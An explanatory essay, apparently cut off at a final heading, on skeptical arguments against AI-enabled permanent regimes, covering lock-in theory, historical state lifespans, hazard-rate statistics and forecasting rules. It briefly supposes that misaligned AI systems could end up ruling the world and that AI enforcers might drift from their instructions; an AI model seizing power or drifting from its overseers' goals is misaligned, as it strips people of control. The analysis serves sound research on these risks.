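# Skeptical arguments that no regime can be made permanently stable

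## What permanent stability means and who claims it is possible

A permanently stable regime is a government that lasts as long as there is a civilization to govern. No such government has ever existed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991. Since the mid-2000s, a few philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued that this record may be a poor guide to the future. Rulers have always died, and they have always depended on other people for policing, soldiering and administration. Advanced AI could do that work, and an AI system does not age. Skeptics reply that something would still bring such a regime down, whether a change of heart among its leaders, a quarrel between them, a fault in the machines or an unforeseen disaster.

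In a 2005 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the short life of the twentieth century's totalitarian states was "inherent or accidental". If such states are short-lived by nature, he reasoned, they probably do not belong among global catastrophic risks. If luck ended them, and later rulers could learn from their failures, totalitarianism is one of the most important of those risks. He feared any technology that helps a regime solve the problem of succession, and any political movement toward world government. The fullest argument that AI would be such a technology is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

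### Four things that can end

When people say that a dictatorship ended, they can mean quite different events.

A ruler can die, retire or be overthrown. After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people, but the Communist Party governed for almost four more decades.

A regime is the rules and the group that decide who holds power in a state. It can end, but it can also outlast any one ruler, as North Korea's has outlasted two. Every ruler so far has needed a ruling coalition, the people whose support keeps the ruler in power, such as army officers, police chiefs and party officials. In most coups, part of the coalition has turned on the ruler or stood aside while others did.

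A system of rule, the general way a country is governed, can end. Examples of such systems are one-party rule and hereditary monarchy. A system may outlast a regime, as when one dynasty overthrows another and keeps the monarchy. A regime may also outlast its system. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began moving toward a market economy, while the same party stayed in charge.

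The fall of a harsh regime ends oppression only if another harsh regime doesn't replace it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites data from V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy. V-Dem classifies every country before 1849 as autocratic, and about half of countries today. Individual autocracies came and went throughout this period. Russia's communist regime fell in 1991, but *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists Russia among the countries whose leaders have recently entrenched and extended their power.

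Evidence that one of these endings will happen is not evidence that the next will. The death of every dictator so far does not show that regimes must end. Even if every regime did end, each tyranny could be replaced by another.

### How long "permanent" is

Writers on this subject use "stable" to mean very different lengths of time. 80,000 Hours calls a totalitarian regime stable if it stays in power for centuries or millennia. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies the problem, uses nearly the same range. Finnveden and colleagues mean at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It helps to distinguish between a century, a millennium and a million years.

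The hazard rate, the chance that something still standing ends in the coming year, makes the gap between them concrete. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. A regime that runs a 1% risk each year therefore has about a 37% chance of lasting a century, a 1-in-23,000 chance of lasting a millennium, and practically no chance of lasting a million years. Solving for *h* gives the rate a regime would need for even odds of lasting each of these periods.

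| Scale | Constant yearly hazard rate that gives even odds |
|---|---|
| A century | 0.7%, or about 1 in 145 |
| A millennium | 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,440 |
| A million years | 0.00007%, or about 1 in 1.4 million |

80,000 Hours thinks that nobody has kept an oppressive regime in unchanging form for much longer than a century. A million years is more than a hundred times as long as writing has existed.

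Hardly anyone claims that a regime could last literally forever. Finnveden and colleagues expect that even the most stable institution could be limited by an encounter with an alien civilization, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. They think a first alien encounter is probably billions of years away, so none of these limits matters much on a scale of millions of years.

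Lock-in is the point after which some feature of the long-run future is very unlikely to change. This definition follows Finnveden and colleagues, who say a feature locks in when there was notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Human extinction would count, and so would a society whose rulers could change everything but never will. They quote but don't adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which requires that the key features be "almost impossible to change". MacAskill objects that wording of this kind misses the central cases, in which powerful people keep shaping society the same way because they want to. Under Finnveden and colleagues' wider definition, a skeptic who argues that rulers change their minds has to show that they will, because being able to change is compatible with lock-in.

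### The permanence thesis

The permanence thesis is the claim that advanced AI makes it feasible to keep one regime or one set of governing goals in force for millions of years or longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not require superintelligence, and they do not claim that stability would be possible as soon as AGI arrives.

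The first concerns storage. Institutions have always passed on their goals through people and documents, and both lose information. The people who wrote the Bible did not record enough of their views for us to know what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind and consult it about new cases. That mind could be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI built for the purpose that had spent a long time learning exactly what the institution's founders meant. Error correction would keep each copy exact, and storing copies in many places would protect against local accidents. The goals would then be lost only if someone deliberately destroyed every copy or a catastrophe reached all of them.

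A stored goal does nothing unless someone acts on it. Today institutions delegate to humans, who have desires of their own. In the second step the authors replace those humans with aligned AI systems, which competently pursue the intended goal and fail only by accident. They concede that nobody knows how to build such systems reliably, but argue that a would-be permanent regime faces an easier version of the problem than AI developers do. Human-level systems would be enough. The regime could check them with slow and wasteful methods, because it could forbid faster rivals. The systems' values would only have to be close to the regime's, since a near match that never needs replacing might preserve more of those values than a long line of human successors. The systems could still drift as they learn, so the authors propose resetting them to earlier versions, supervising them and testing them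 repeatedly.

The last step is defense against all other threats. Suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up a "dominant institution", meaning a governing body with uncontested military and economic superiority over everyone else. It could run its police, army and administration with AI enforcers, systems that do the work regimes once needed people to do. Loyal systems could far outnumber both the human population and any disloyal AI. The institution would then need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, from creating a rival of comparable strength, and perhaps from leaving for parts of space it did not control. Natural disasters would rarely threaten it, because it could keep spare copies of everything and would not depend on sunlight or crops.

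The authors call their arguments about storage and defense "solid" but are somewhat less certain that AI systems could be built to carry out the goals and kept aligned with them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing, giving up growth and new technology to avoid situations its founders never considered. Leaving alien encounters aside, they think it more likely than not that a society stable for a trillion years is possible, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. These are probabilities that someone could build such a society, not that one will exist.

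Finnveden and colleagues insist on this distinction. They allow that there may be almost no humans who want an institution they could not later change, and that most people might come to similar views after long enough reflection. They do offer one argument about likelihood, which is that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly enter one over a long enough period. Skeptics usually also assume a constant rate, but they apply it to collapse, arguing that a regime with a fixed chance of collapsing each year will eventually collapse.

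Some skeptics argue that no regime can be made permanent because alignment is difficult. But the authors doubt that human politics would carry on as before if alignment failed. They think misaligned AI systems would more probably end up ruling the world. Failed alignment could therefore stop a human regime from becoming permanent and still not give anyone their freedom back.

### Who else takes the thesis seriously

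Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts "unrecoverable dystopia" among the existential catastrophes, next to extinction and a collapse from which civilization never recovers.

MacAskill largely accepts the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* and makes a stronger claim about likelihood. In his Forethought essay, he says he thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any individual or regime, and that events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects of this kind. He also describes how a government might become permanent from a modest start, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are nearly certain of ten years in power use that time to become nearly certain of the next twenty, then of the next forty, and so on.

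His example doesn't include a failure rate, but if each period had a 5% chance of ending the regime, the regime would have about a 42% chance of surviving all seventeen. Each period is twice as long as the one before, and together they last about 1.3 million years. If the yearly risk had instead stayed at its first-decade level, the regime would almost certainly have fallen within two thousand years. Its long survival therefore depends on the yearly risk halving from each period to the next, and most skeptical arguments amount to reasons why that risk would stop falling.

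80,000 Hours is more cautious. Its rough estimate for the next century is about 0.3%, the product of three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand years or more. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Caplan's window is ten times as long. According to 80,000 Hours, he would lower his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raise it to 25% if only one country is left. All of these numbers are informal judgments, and 80,000 Hours says that its own could be much too high or too low.

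### Three strengths of skepticism

Skeptics of the permanence thesis may hold that permanence is impossible, that it is unlikely, or that nobody has shown it to be possible. The three positions need different amounts of proof.

To show that permanence is impossible, a skeptic has to find a cause of collapse that no regime could remove, whatever its technology. In terms of hazard rates, this means showing that the yearly risk of collapse has a floor above zero. Over the longest timescales, even a very low floor is enough. A regime that can never get its yearly risk below 1 in 100,000 has at best a 99% chance of lasting a millennium and roughly a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting a million years. Proving that the floor exists is hard because the proof has to cover regimes that nobody has designed yet.

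It is much easier to show that permanence is unlikely than that it is impossible. Leaders may not want it, rivals may stop them, or the attempt may fail for ordinary reasons. The 0.3% estimate is a claim about likelihood, so it does not contradict Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who argue only that permanence is feasible.

The economist Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) mostly argues that the case for lock-in is unproven. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had relied on the fact that AI systems need never die. Hanson replied that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change, and that software is immortal but still rots. He found only one route to a world takeover in the book, a sudden leap in ability by a single AI system, and thought it improbable. If Hanson is right, the thesis loses some of its support, but a permanent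 regime could still have a real chance of coming about.

Skeptics often shift from one of these positions to another. Those who point out that no regime has lasted tend to treat this as proof that permanent stability is impossible, but it is only evidence that permanent stability is unlikely.

### The arguments against permanence

Eight arguments make up most of the skeptical case:

- Every past regime has ended or is still young by these standards, and defenders of the thesis have to explain why regimes run with AI would differ, which they do by arguing that the old causes of collapse could disappear.
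- Rulers change their minds, and some loosen their own grip on power.
- Ruling groups split, and a group that no longer needs many supporters can still fight over who leads it.
- AI enforcers may drift from their instructions as they learn, even if the original instructions survive intact.
- New technology opens ways out of control, but a regime that blocks it also gives up a source of strength.
- Rigid systems fail to adapt when conditions change, and over a million years conditions will change.
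- Total control grows more costly as there are more people, machines and places to watch.
- Rare catastrophes strike, and a single event may disable many safeguards that looked independent.

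## How long states and regimes have lasted

Some researchers have collected start and end dates for dozens or hundreds of states to find out how high the yearly risk of ending was and whether it changed with age. If the risk rises with age, a regime meant to be permanent has to overcome something like aging. If it falls, the longer a regime has lasted, the more likely it is to survive another century.

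### Survival curves

A survival curve gives the share of a group that lasts at least a given time. It starts at 100% and drops as members come to an end.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant *h* per year. The share of states still standing after *t* years is then about e^(−*ht*), the average lifespan is 1/*h*, and the median is about 0.69 times the average. Statisticians call such lifespans memoryless because the hazard rate does not depend on age. A memoryless state that is 500 years old is as likely to end next year as one founded last week. Radioactive atoms decay this way, but people's risk of dying climbs steeply through adult life.

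### Studies that found no ageing

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, analyzed 41 ancient empires, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera had compiled for 3000 BCE to 600 CE. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, and Arbesman concluded that an empire's rate of collapse did not depend on its age. In the table of durations in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, 27 of the 41 empires lasted at least a century, 10 at least three centuries and 4 at least five. A constant rate of collapse with a 220-year average lifespan would give 26, 10 and 4.

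The 41 cases are a small sample, and none is later than 600 CE. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years, taken from a database built by three economists to study trade. The average lifespan was 298 years, or 277 without the few empires that lasted more than 1,500. The median was 210 years and the standard deviation was 310, compared with 207 and 298 for a memoryless process with the same average.

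Ciliberti then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the widest gap between an observed curve and a predicted one. He got a p-value of 0.71, meaning that if lifespans were memoryless, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 71% of the time. He points out that the test found no evidence against the memoryless model but does not prove it. The test was also lenient, because he estimated the 298-year average from the same data.

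Centuries of experience do not make an empire safer. Ciliberti attributes this to competition with neighbours who are also adapting, so that an old empire has to keep changing just to hold its place. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. The explanation would not apply to a dominant institution, which would have no rivals.

### Studies that found ageing

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Scheffer and colleagues (2023), who applied methods from research on human mortality to 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states*. The risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries after a state's founding and then levelled off, so a few states could last far longer than usual. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, a press release from one team member's employer, contrasts this with human ageing, in which the risk of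 death doubles every six or seven years without levelling off. The team found the pattern in Europe, in the early civilizations of the Americas and in China. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), they also found it in Seshat, a second database of 291 polities that archaeologists maintain.

Both camps, including Scheffer and colleagues, find a roughly constant hazard rate for states more than two hundred years old. They disagree about younger states, where the choice of which states to count may matter a good deal.

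The 324 states come from a database that *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes. Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, included a polity only if its institutions could work without relying on its ruler's charisma. That is a reasonable definition of a state, but it excludes conquests that fell apart when the conqueror died, which are the polities most likely to end young. Leaving them out makes young states look less likely to end than they were, and so makes the later rise in risk look steeper. Short-lived states are also the most likely to have left no record.

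Ciliberti's and Arbesman's data both leave out some of the early years of empires. Empires are, on average, already about two thirds of their maximum size when they enter Ciliberti's database, and Arbesman's data come from Taagepera, who dated empires from what he called their "adulthood". If the first decades after a state's founding are unusually safe, we would expect data that omit some of them to show a roughly flat hazard rate. A test on 41 empires would also probably miss a modest rise in risk.

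*Cliophysics*, a study of how long African polities have lasted since decolonization, reports a different pattern in some countries, where the failure rate is U-shaped. The risk is high just after a new political order begins, then low and steady, then high again as the order loses legitimacy. More than 70% of the countries with this pattern rank as seriously or extremely fragile states. In other countries, the failure rate follows other shapes. Most African states became independent only after 1950, so the data cover decades and cannot confirm or refute a pattern that takes two centuries to appear. They do suggest that new regimes are not always at low risk of failure.

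Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026) make a more ambitious claim about ageing in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, which fits one curve to the territory of fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. In their equation, territory grows at a steady rate minus a burden of administration and coordination. This burden, which they call the "chronophage", or time-eater, grows exponentially until it exceeds the steady rate and the empire shrinks. For Britain, the fitted burden grows at about 7% a year. Britain's overseas colonial service grew from roughly 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, which the researchers estimate as growth of 5–7% a year.

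The fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The burden in the equation grows with time, whatever the size of the empire, so the model assumes decline and cannot test for it. A curve with three adjustable shape parameters can follow most rises and falls, and the team picked empires that had already declined. They also smoothed the record by removing sudden losses as probable reporting artefacts. One of these, Portugal's loss of 90% of its area between 1820 and 1822, was real, since Brazil became independent in 1822. Their series for China runs from the Qing dynasty through the Republic of China to Taiwan after 1949, although another regime governs nearly all of the territory that disappears from the curve.

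A regime can also survive the loss of territory, as Britain's did when it gave up its empire. Ciliberti, who used the number of modern countries inside an empire's borders as a rough measure of size, found that empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size, stayed there and then collapsed suddenly. Only the longer-lived ones shrank first, over roughly the last fifth of their lives. This difference is hard to reconcile with a single law of rise, peak and decline. The later discussion of rigidity and adaptation covers why states might grow fragile with age.

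### What counts as an ending

If the hazard rate is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of endings divided by the total number of years observed. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total, which gives one ending every 298 years. A researcher who counts more events as endings gets a higher rate from the same history.

In *Here today, gone tomorrow*, Haywood presents work with two colleagues on the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Reigns were memoryless throughout this period, meaning that the chance of a reign ending in a given year did not depend on how long the emperor had already ruled. Their half-life was 10 years, which is a hazard rate of about 6.7% a year. To the team's surprise, an emperor's age when he took the throne made no difference either. They also tested whether the pattern could come from a mixture of different kinds of reign.

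Dynasties lasted much longer than emperors. Chi Xu, a co-author of Scheffer's, puts the upper limit for a dynasty at around 300 years. The imperial system lasted from 221 BCE to 1912, more than 2,100 years. Kemp cites an earlier study that counted 22 dynasties in this period. Counting one empire instead would replace 22 lifespans with a single one of over two millennia. The answer to how long Chinese autocracy lasted can therefore be ten years, a couple of centuries or two thousand years, depending on whether the question is about rulers, dynasties or the system of rule. Dynasties are the closest comparison for the permanence thesis, which requires a regime to keep control of who succeeds its rulers but not to keep the rulers themselves.

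Roman emperors followed a different pattern from Chinese ones. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* (2020) covers 175 emperors, including the Byzantine ones, and measures only the time to a violent death. A constant hazard rate fitted the data poorly. A power law, a curve that falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, fitted better once its steepness could change at certain points in a reign. The difference from China may come from the politics of the two empires or simply from counting violent deaths instead of all ends of reigns.

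Researchers' choices differ just as much for states. Taagepera's table gives Byzantium 350 years from 395, although Constantinople did not fall to the Ottomans until 1453. Crusaders had also captured and partitioned the city in 1204. According to Resilience, Scheffer's team handled disputes over dates by giving a range. Ciliberti writes that his source treats the Roman and Byzantine Empires as one long entity and each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Yet his own list of the longest-lived empires seems to count Rome and Byzantium separately, at just over a thousand years each. Merging them would turn two lifespans of a thousand years into one of two thousand, but would change the average across 168 cases by less than two years. Splitting or merging all of China's dynasties would change it more, as would applying either rule consistently worldwide.

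Kemp acknowledges that his dates for when each state began and ended follow common expert opinion, and that experts seldom define either a beginning or an end. His endings include total collapse, Rome's change from republic to empire, and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. He calls separating collapse from a change of elite one of the most useful next steps. The distinction matters to the skeptical argument because one tyranny can replace another.

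The longest lifespans bear most directly on permanence, but they are also among the least certain. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted 1,000 years in Taagepera's table and around 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Kemp left out both Elam and Venice, another of Ciliberti's thousand-year cases, because it was unclear whether they qualified as states or when they began and ended. He also excluded city-states. Taagepera wrote that few empires or states have lasted a thousand years, and there are too few to tell whether the risk of ending stays constant at that age or starts to fall.

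There is also a bias in the other direction. Scheffer's team studied premodern states partly because a state's full lifespan can be measured only after it has ended. A sample of only ended states leaves out any survivors, so it tends to overstate the hazard rate. The bias is probably small when nearly every state from a period has ended, but it would be large if a few very durable states still existed.

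### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the pattern that the longer something has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. A book in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one in print for three. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the effect after Lindy's, a delicatessen mentioned in an article about how long comedians' careers last. If the effect holds for regimes, a regime that survives its first few centuries becomes steadily less likely to fall in any given year.

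In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) works out which patterns of lifespans produce this effect. One is a power law, in which the share of a group still standing at age *t* is (*m*/*t*)^*a*, where *m* is a minimum age that all members reach and *a* is a fixed number. A member of any age *t* then has a (1/2)^*a* chance of reaching 2*t*. Its hazard rate is *a*/*t*, which falls with age. When *a* is 1, a member always has even odds of doubling its age and a one-in-three chance of tripling it. Its hazard rate is 2% a year at age 50 and 0.2% a year at age 500.

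Conversely, if the expected remaining life of something is always proportional to its age, its lifespan has to follow a power law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, derives this in an appendix. But Ord notes that people who say "it will last as long again" often confuse two claims. The median remaining life equals the present age when *a* is 1, while the average remaining life equals it when *a* is 2. Both cannot be true of the same thing, because the average is infinite when *a* is 1.

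A power law of this kind might mean that things get tougher as they age, but Ord shows that the Lindy effect can also appear when nothing gets tougher. Suppose there are 1,000 regimes, half of them fragile, with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, and half sturdy, with a constant rate of 0.1%. The average rate is 0.55% at the start. After 500 years, about 3 fragile regimes and 303 sturdy ones remain, and their average rate is 0.11%. The average falls because nearly all the fragile regimes have ended, even though each regime's own rate stays the same.

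Ord does the same calculation for a constant hazard rate that is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum *K*. Averaging the curves e^(−*kt*) over those rates gives a survival curve of (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*). For large *t* this is approximately 1/(*Kt*), a power law with *a* equal to 1. A constant but unknown hazard rate therefore gives even odds of doubling in age. This applies to a single regime as well as to a population, because the regime's survival is evidence against the higher rates. Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a similar result two centuries ago. If someone draws *n* white balls in a row from an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(*n* + 2).

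Ord shows that the effect still appears if each object's hazard rate rises as a power of its age, so long as the scale of the rate is uncertain in the same way. It disappears if the rate rises exponentially, as it does in older humans. A flat hazard rate among old states, like the one Scheffer and colleagues found, might therefore result from two opposite trends, with individual states getting weaker while the weakest drop out of the sample.

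The most important condition for permanence is that the mixture includes hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero. If every possible rate is above some fixed floor, the survival curve eventually becomes exponential again and the Lindy effect fades. A skeptic who can prove such a floor can therefore disregard how long a regime has already survived. Without that proof, the odds over very long periods depend almost entirely on how much probability one gives to rates near zero, and the historical record provides almost no evidence about those rates. Neither Ciliberti's data nor Scheffer's show a hazard rate that falls with age, so the Lindy effect is not visible among past states. It can still describe what an observer should believe about a new kind of regime whose rate is unknown.

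### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to forecast how long something will last without data on past lifespans. If someone observes a thing at a random moment of its existence, the chance that its present age is at most a fraction *X* of its eventual total is *X*. It follows that the chance of its lasting at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). It therefore has an even chance of at least doubling its present age, and there is a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age.

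Gott had thought of the method in 1969, on a visit to the Berlin Wall, when he predicted that the wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. He also applied the method to the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day his paper appeared, and Ord reports that about 94% left office within the 95% range. But that range is very wide, running from about three more months to 390 more years for a leader ten years into office.

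The physicist Carlton Caves, a longtime critic of the rule, accepts in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that half of all things in progress are in the first half of their lives, but argues that this applies to a thing only while the observer doesn't know its age. Once the age is known, the chance of surviving to some later age is the height of the survival curve at that age divided by its height now, and where the observer happened to look is irrelevant. This gives Gott's answer only if the curve is a power law with *a* equal to 1, the curve that Ord's unknown constant hazard rate approaches. Caves concludes that the rule is the best available guide only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale of its own.

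To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department in 1999 and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

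Ord explains why the estimates could be so good for the leaders and so bad for the dogs. Averaged over every moment of every lifespan, an estimate that the remaining life equals the present age is too high exactly as often as it is too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans. The estimate is therefore well calibrated, but it can be very inaccurate for a particular dog whose age is known.

The average lifespans of past states are in the low hundreds of years, so states have an identifiable time scale. By Caves's standard, anyone forecasting how long an ordinary state will last should use those data rather than Gott's rule. The rule is more defensible for a regime so different from earlier ones that their lifespans don't help predict its own, and whether AI could create such a regime is a question about technology.

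### A regime 77 years old

The People's Republic of China turned 77 on 1 October 2026. The methods above give very different odds for a regime of that age.

| Further time | Constant hazard of 1 in 220 | Constant hazard of 1 in 298 | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 63% | 71% | 44% |
| 1,000 years | 1.1% | 3.5% | 7% |
| 1 million years | effectively zero | effectively zero | about 1 in 13,000 |

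The two constant rates are Arbesman's and Ciliberti's averages converted to yearly risks. They ignore the regime's age, as a memoryless process requires. Choosing one dataset of empires over the other changes the odds of lasting a thousand years by a factor of three. Gott's rule gives lower odds of survival than Ciliberti's rate over the next few centuries, because the regime has lasted only 77 years. After a little under 700 years it gives higher odds, and over a million years the gap is enormous. At Ciliberti's yearly risk of 1 in 298, the chance of lasting a million years is less than 1 in 10^1,000.

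To have even odds of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly collapse risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, some 4,800 times lower than Ciliberti's historical rate. At that risk, the empires in his data would most likely have had no collapses in their 50,000 years of combined rule, instead of the 168 that occurred.

The historical rate at which regimes end makes permanence look hopeless only if that rate applies to the regime in question. Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a new regime has a hazard rate of 1 in 298 per year and thinks there is a 1% chance that the rate is 1 in 1.4 million. The regime then has about a 0.5% chance of lasting a million years, practically all of it from the 1% case. If the regime is still standing after 1,000 years, the observer should raise that 1% to about 22%, and after 2,000 years to about 89%. The initial 1% is a guess about whether someone could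 remove the causes that ended past empires, so it cannot come from a count of those empires.

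## Whether past endings tell us anything about regimes run with AI

The simplest argument against permanence is that nobody has ever achieved it. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Every regime except those now standing has ended.
2. A regime run with AI would resemble those regimes in the ways that matter.
3. So a regime run with AI will end too.

Every past regime has ended, but only because a regime that is still standing does not count as past. This would be true even if history contained two regimes and only one had fallen. The argument's force comes from how many regimes have ended and how quickly. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, assembled dates for more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories between 1789 and 2016. Their opening sentence, "All political regimes eventually die", goes further than their data, since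 some of the regimes were still in power in 2016.

A skeptic has to show that a regime run with AI would end long before a million years had passed. The yearly rate at which past regimes collapsed can show this if it also applies to such regimes. The absence of any million-year regime cannot show it, because the oldest states are only about five thousand years old.

The argument from past endings depends on how closely new regimes resemble old ones, and any regime can be grouped with others in many ways. Philosophers call the choice of group the reference-class problem. A world government run with AI would belong to the class of all regimes, which has thousands of members, most of them gone. It would also belong to the class of regimes with no foreign rival and the class whose police and soldiers are machines, and neither has had any members yet.

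Even for regimes run without AI, a forecast of how long one will last depends on which past regimes it is compared with. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Monarchies failed at about 2% a year and military regimes at about 13%, roughly six times as often.

### Four causes of collapse that AI might remove

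The main reply to the inductive argument is that AI would remove the causes that ended past regimes. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four of these causes, but they do not present the list as complete. They claim only that past instability is weak evidence that stability will be impossible.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious way that past regimes have ended. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face none of these pressures because there would be no outsiders.

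Ageing and death force a regime to hand power to new people, who may want different things. AI systems do not age, so they would not need successors.

New technology can change what people value. Farming brought larger groups together and favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. The authors expect such upheavals to stop at technological maturity, the point at which no major technology remains to be invented. They think a dominant coalition could be safe before then, because a new technology helps one faction overthrow another only if the two are already close in strength.

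Internal rebellion takes two forms. Sometimes soldiers or security officers launch a coup or let one succeed, and sometimes rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal. Loyal AI enforcers would prevent such defections, and a large enough advantage in power would let the regime defeat the rebels. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that if leaders could choose the preferences of AI systems, and perhaps of children, they might not need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel.

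The historical record suggests that this list leaves out a common way for regimes to end. Djuve and colleagues found that the two most common were coups, which the list covers as internal rebellion, and changes guided by the incumbents themselves, such as an autocracy's own move to democracy or an elected president's seizure of extra powers. Incumbents can change the rules without an invasion, a rebellion or a ruler's death, and obedient AI enforcers would carry out the change as faithfully as any other order. Finnveden and colleagues can answer that the AI systems would serve the founders' stored goals rather than whoever held office. But that protects a regime only if its founders were willing to give up the power to change those goals later.

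### Whether competition between states would end

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays arguing that this century may be the most important in history. Part of his case was that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this one of the two weakest parts of the series and his original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He wrote this before Finnveden and colleagues published their fuller argument.

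His list of what has kept societies changing overlaps with theirs. He adds generational turnover, the limits on what any government can see and control, natural events such as droughts, and the fact that most governments today want to improve their societies rather than keep them fixed. He thinks advanced technology could weaken all of these. At the extreme, a government might run its whole population as software, in a virtual environment programmed to reset whenever something important changed.

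Karnofsky is much less sure about competition between societies. A government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad, and technology gives new tools to attackers as well as defenders. He sees three ways this competition might end. A lead of a few months in AI could turn into the equivalent of centuries of scientific progress, enough for one power to dominate. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit to leaving each other alone. Or settlements in space could prove much easier to defend than to attack. He thinks any of these might happen but does not predict that one will.

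The philosopher Eric Schliesser makes the same point more forcefully. MacAskill's 2022 book cited *AGI and Lock-in*, and Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that the dominant institution described there presupposes something close to world peace. He thinks it utopian to expect the great powers to agree on such an institution under the stress of climate change.

This is a good objection to the claim that a permanent regime is likely. It is much weaker against the claim that one is feasible, which concerns what the powers could do if they agreed. A permanent regime could also arise without agreement. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill expects AI-driven growth to be so fast that even a small lead could give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. A single country could also entrench its regime within its borders, then keep a stable share of world power or come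 to dominate later.

Schliesser also questions MacAskill's comparison of the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a time of competing philosophies that MacAskill thinks gave way to a more rigid culture. Schliesser points out that historians also call this the Warring States period, and suggests that the absence of an empire helped varied ideas flourish. On this reading, political unity explains much of what MacAskill attributes to technology. Yet Chinese dynasties kept falling for two thousand years after unification in 221 BCE. That is some evidence that removing rival states would not be enough to make a regime permanent, though imperial China always had enemies on its borders and was never a world government.

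Schliesser also criticizes the expectation that innovation will slow down. MacAskill's book relied partly on a growth model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a shrinking population leads to fewer new ideas. Schliesser quotes Jones's warning that the results are not a forecast and that AI might keep growth going, and adds that small errors in such a model matter more the further ahead one looks. The objection is weaker against the 2025 essay, where MacAskill instead expects a burst of AI-driven discovery that uses up most of what there is to discover. But that essay's argument still depends on the supply of disruptive inventions running low, and nobody knows how large the supply is.

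MacAskill answers the argument from past upheaval by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball always settles in one slot. Constant change so far therefore does not imply constant change forever. The logic is correct, but we know that the ball will settle because friction slows it and nothing pushes it again. The two sides disagree about whether societies have anything like friction. MacAskill thinks they do because of the technologies already described, though he does not claim certainty. He estimates that the spread in how good or bad the long-run future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans.

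### Why removing most causes is not enough

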